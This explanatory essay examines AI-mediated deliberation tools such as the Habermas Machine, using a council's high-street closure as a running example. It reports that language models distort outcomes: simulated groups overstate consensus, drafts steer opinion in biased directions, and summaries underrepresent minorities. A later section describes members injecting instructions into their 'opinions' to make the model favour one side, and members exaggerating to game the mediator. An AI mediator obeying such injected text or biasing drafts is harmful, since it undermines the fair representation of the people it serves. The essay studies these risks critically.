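The two methods identified mostly different people. Those who thought they were in a minority often expressed uncertainty. Some wanted more data on tariffs, for example, but so did many others. The software picked out rare reasons, such as the idea that tariffs restart conversations about race. The tenant's message about old wiring would probably be unusual in the same way, and an agency most needs that kind of information from a consultation.

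The gaps are modest, and the small model that measured them matched people's ratings only moderately well (a correlation of about 0.48). A short summary of 1,000 opinions also can't give much space to a rare one. The study shows that summaries represent minorities less well than they represent other people, but not that minorities get less than their proportional share.

### Simulated groups that agree too often

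AI representatives that deliberate for people might report agreement that the people themselves would not have reached. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) tested this using 100 human groups' discussions of a well-known logic puzzle, in which people must decide which of four cards to turn over to check whether a rule is true.

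Shao created an AI agent for each participant and gave it the answer that person had chosen before the discussion. The agents then discussed the puzzle without seeing what the people had said. For the 45 groups in which every person had spoken, the human discussions ended with everyone giving the same answer 51% of the time. The AI discussions did so 85% of the time with the model in chat mode and 96% in reasoning mode.

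This comparison leaves out groups with silent members because they make human agreement hard to measure. About a fifth of all participants never posted a message. Across all 100 groups, the human agreement rate was 24% if Shao counted silent members' last recorded answers and 57% if Shao ignored them.

The extra agreement did not make the AI groups reliable. Shao also replaced the puzzle's usual letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern", so that the model couldn't recall the famous answer. In reasoning mode, 99% of the groups still agreed, but 74% of all groups agreed on a wrong answer.

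The study covers one puzzle and mainly one model, though a second model also agreed too often. Shao also mentions a task with no correct answer, on which simulated groups agreed too little. A council therefore couldn't correct a simulated result by subtracting a fixed amount of agreement. The Habermas Machine avoids some of this risk because its simulated votes only select drafts, which the members then rank themselves.

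### Agreeable because it is vague

A statement usually has to be less specific to satisfy more people. Even when a list has room for several statements, the wrong selection rule can favour vague ones. Fish and colleagues give an example with two people and two places on the list, and the table applies this example to the high street.

| Statement | Ruth's rating | Uma's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Close the street because of the fumes | 3 | 0 |
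| Leave it open for the shops | 0 | 3 |
| Make the high street better for everyone | 2 | 2 |
| Balance the needs of people and cars | 2 | 2 |

A rule that adds up each person's ratings would choose the last two statements, which give Ruth and Uma 4 points each instead of 3. Fish and colleagues' rule assigns each person one statement, so it chooses the first two. They designed it this way because a list of inoffensive statements reveals little about what people think.

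A council that needs a single text can't solve the problem by listing two. Still, in a study by Tessler and colleagues, 155 outside readers found the Habermas Machine's statements clearer and more informative than those of human mediators, so the machine does not seem to have won support in small groups by being vague. Before the vote, a council could ask each member privately how many days of closure the text requires, since different answers would mean that the members agree only on the wording.

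In politics, people often settle for wording they find acceptable, and this can be enough. Tessler and colleagues (2026) use "common ground" for claims that people accept for the purposes of a discussion without necessarily believing them. The councillors' different reasons matter little if the text specifies what will happen, such as closing the street on Sundays, rather than calling for "a better balance between people and cars".

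### Agreement without understanding

Habermas held that people should reach agreement by exchanging reasons, which is a stricter test than endorsing a text. *Deliberation as a condition for meaningful participation in health and healthcare research* summarises his theory as requiring that people be able to question claims, ask for reasons and revise their interpretations together. *Energy conflicts and crisis of democracy* describes his "ideal speech situation" as one in which only the quality of the arguments counts and differences in power have no influence.

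The Habermas Machine passes only part of this test. Members write in private, so nobody can interrupt or intimidate them. But if Will tells the machine that its draft ignores disabled people, Uma can't ask him what he means or answer him, and the machine reconciles their reasons for them.

Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the design reflects a very narrow idea of deliberation, one that overvalues agreement, confines people to taking part alone and in private, and divides the process into stages in which they only produce and rate opinions. On this view, finding a text that people endorse is only part of the purpose of deliberation, and the machine leaves people with a secondary role in it. In an article discussed in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe makes the related argument that Habermas did not want deliberation designed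 to produce consensus, so a system named after him that optimises for consensus may conflict with his theory.

In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, Henrik Skaug Sætra asks whether participants in the experiments came to respect their opponents or only accepted a compromise in wording. The experiments did not measure trust, respect or empathy between participants. Sætra also worries that people who consider a machine neutral will examine its statements less critically.

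The evidence from participant surveys is mixed. Participants reported moving closer to the group's opinion after 30% of discussions and no change after 60%. Yet after two-thirds of discussions, they thought the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original text. They may have learned from each other, or the machine may have written more clearly.

Critics can also compare the machine with an ideal meeting that rarely takes place. In actual meetings, people interrupt, defer to senior colleagues and keep quiet, so those meetings fail Habermas's test too. A machine mediator can add to a discussion instead of replacing it. The councillors could read the machine's draft and then question each other about it in one two-hour meeting, which would take ten hours of their combined time.

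A private process can also be useful as one step in a longer one. *Language, agency, and deliberation* notes that a forum may fall short by itself but still help a wider democratic system, for example by setting an agenda. This reply works best if people discuss the result elsewhere. If the council adopts the machine's text without a debate, nobody will have exchanged reasons at any stage.

How much this matters depends partly on what the text leaves open. Suppose the main bus route is cut during the trial of Sunday closing. Councillors who understand why the others agreed can guess which changes the others would accept, but those who know only the text will have to start the discussion again.

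### Exaggerating to the mediator

A member may gain by exaggerating if the mediator adds up how strongly people feel. Suppose the mediator predicts the following ratings from the councillors' opinions and picks the statement with the highest total.

| | Close it | Close it at weekends | Leave it open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Vera | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Sam | 0 | 10 | 7 |
| Uma | 0 | 5 | 10 |
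| Will | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 20 | 30 | 27 |

Closing at weekends wins. But if Uma writes that it would ruin every shop, and the mediator lowers her rating for it from 5 to 1, its total falls to 26 and leaving the street open wins. The Habermas Machine avoids this by using rankings, but rankings don't record how strongly people feel, so Will's objection on behalf of his mother counts no more than a mild preference.

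Rankings protect the vote from manipulation, but members might still influence the drafting by exaggerating their views. The model writes candidate statements from members' opinions, so an extreme opinion might lead it to propose milder closures, much as an extreme opening demand can shift a negotiation. Revised statements also gave minorities more weight than first drafts did, which could encourage members to object more strongly than they feel. Both points are inferences from the design.

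Rankings don't remove every reason to lie either. With three or more options, any voting rule that doesn't let one person dictate the result will sometimes reward an insincere vote. Working out which insincere vote would help used to take some skill. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026) sets out a test of whether language models can do it from a plain-language description of an election. A model that can do this could advise Uma.

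A member could also attack the software directly by submitting an "opinion" that contains instructions to the model to favour one side. Fish and colleagues say their method needs protection against this before anyone uses it for important decisions. Letting members put their own statements to the vote would help, because they would then have alternatives to a manipulated draft.

### Who chooses the model

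Whoever chooses the mediator may have more influence than any member who exaggerates. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) reports that models from several popular families systematically push texts on contested topics in particular directions when drafting or improving them. In the paper's mathematical model of a social network, such biases can grow as people influence each other and shift the opinion of the whole group.

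A council is much smaller than a social network, but one biased draft can set the starting point for its discussion. Tessler and colleagues found no clear sign that biased statements caused the shifts in opinion in their experiments. That result applies only to the model they trained, so a council that buys a different model would have to test that one for bias.

The people who train a mediator can influence it too. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that people whose ratings teach a model what others prefer may gain by misreporting their own preferences. A campaign that supplied enough of these ratings could affect many groups without joining any of them.

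Tessler and colleagues' 2026 paper leaves open who should train and run such systems. The councillors could agree on a model and its instructions before the dispute begins, when nobody knows which side a bias would help. They could also have models from two companies write drafts and rank all the drafts together. If both models leaned the same way, the councillors would still need to notice the bias themselves and write a better version.
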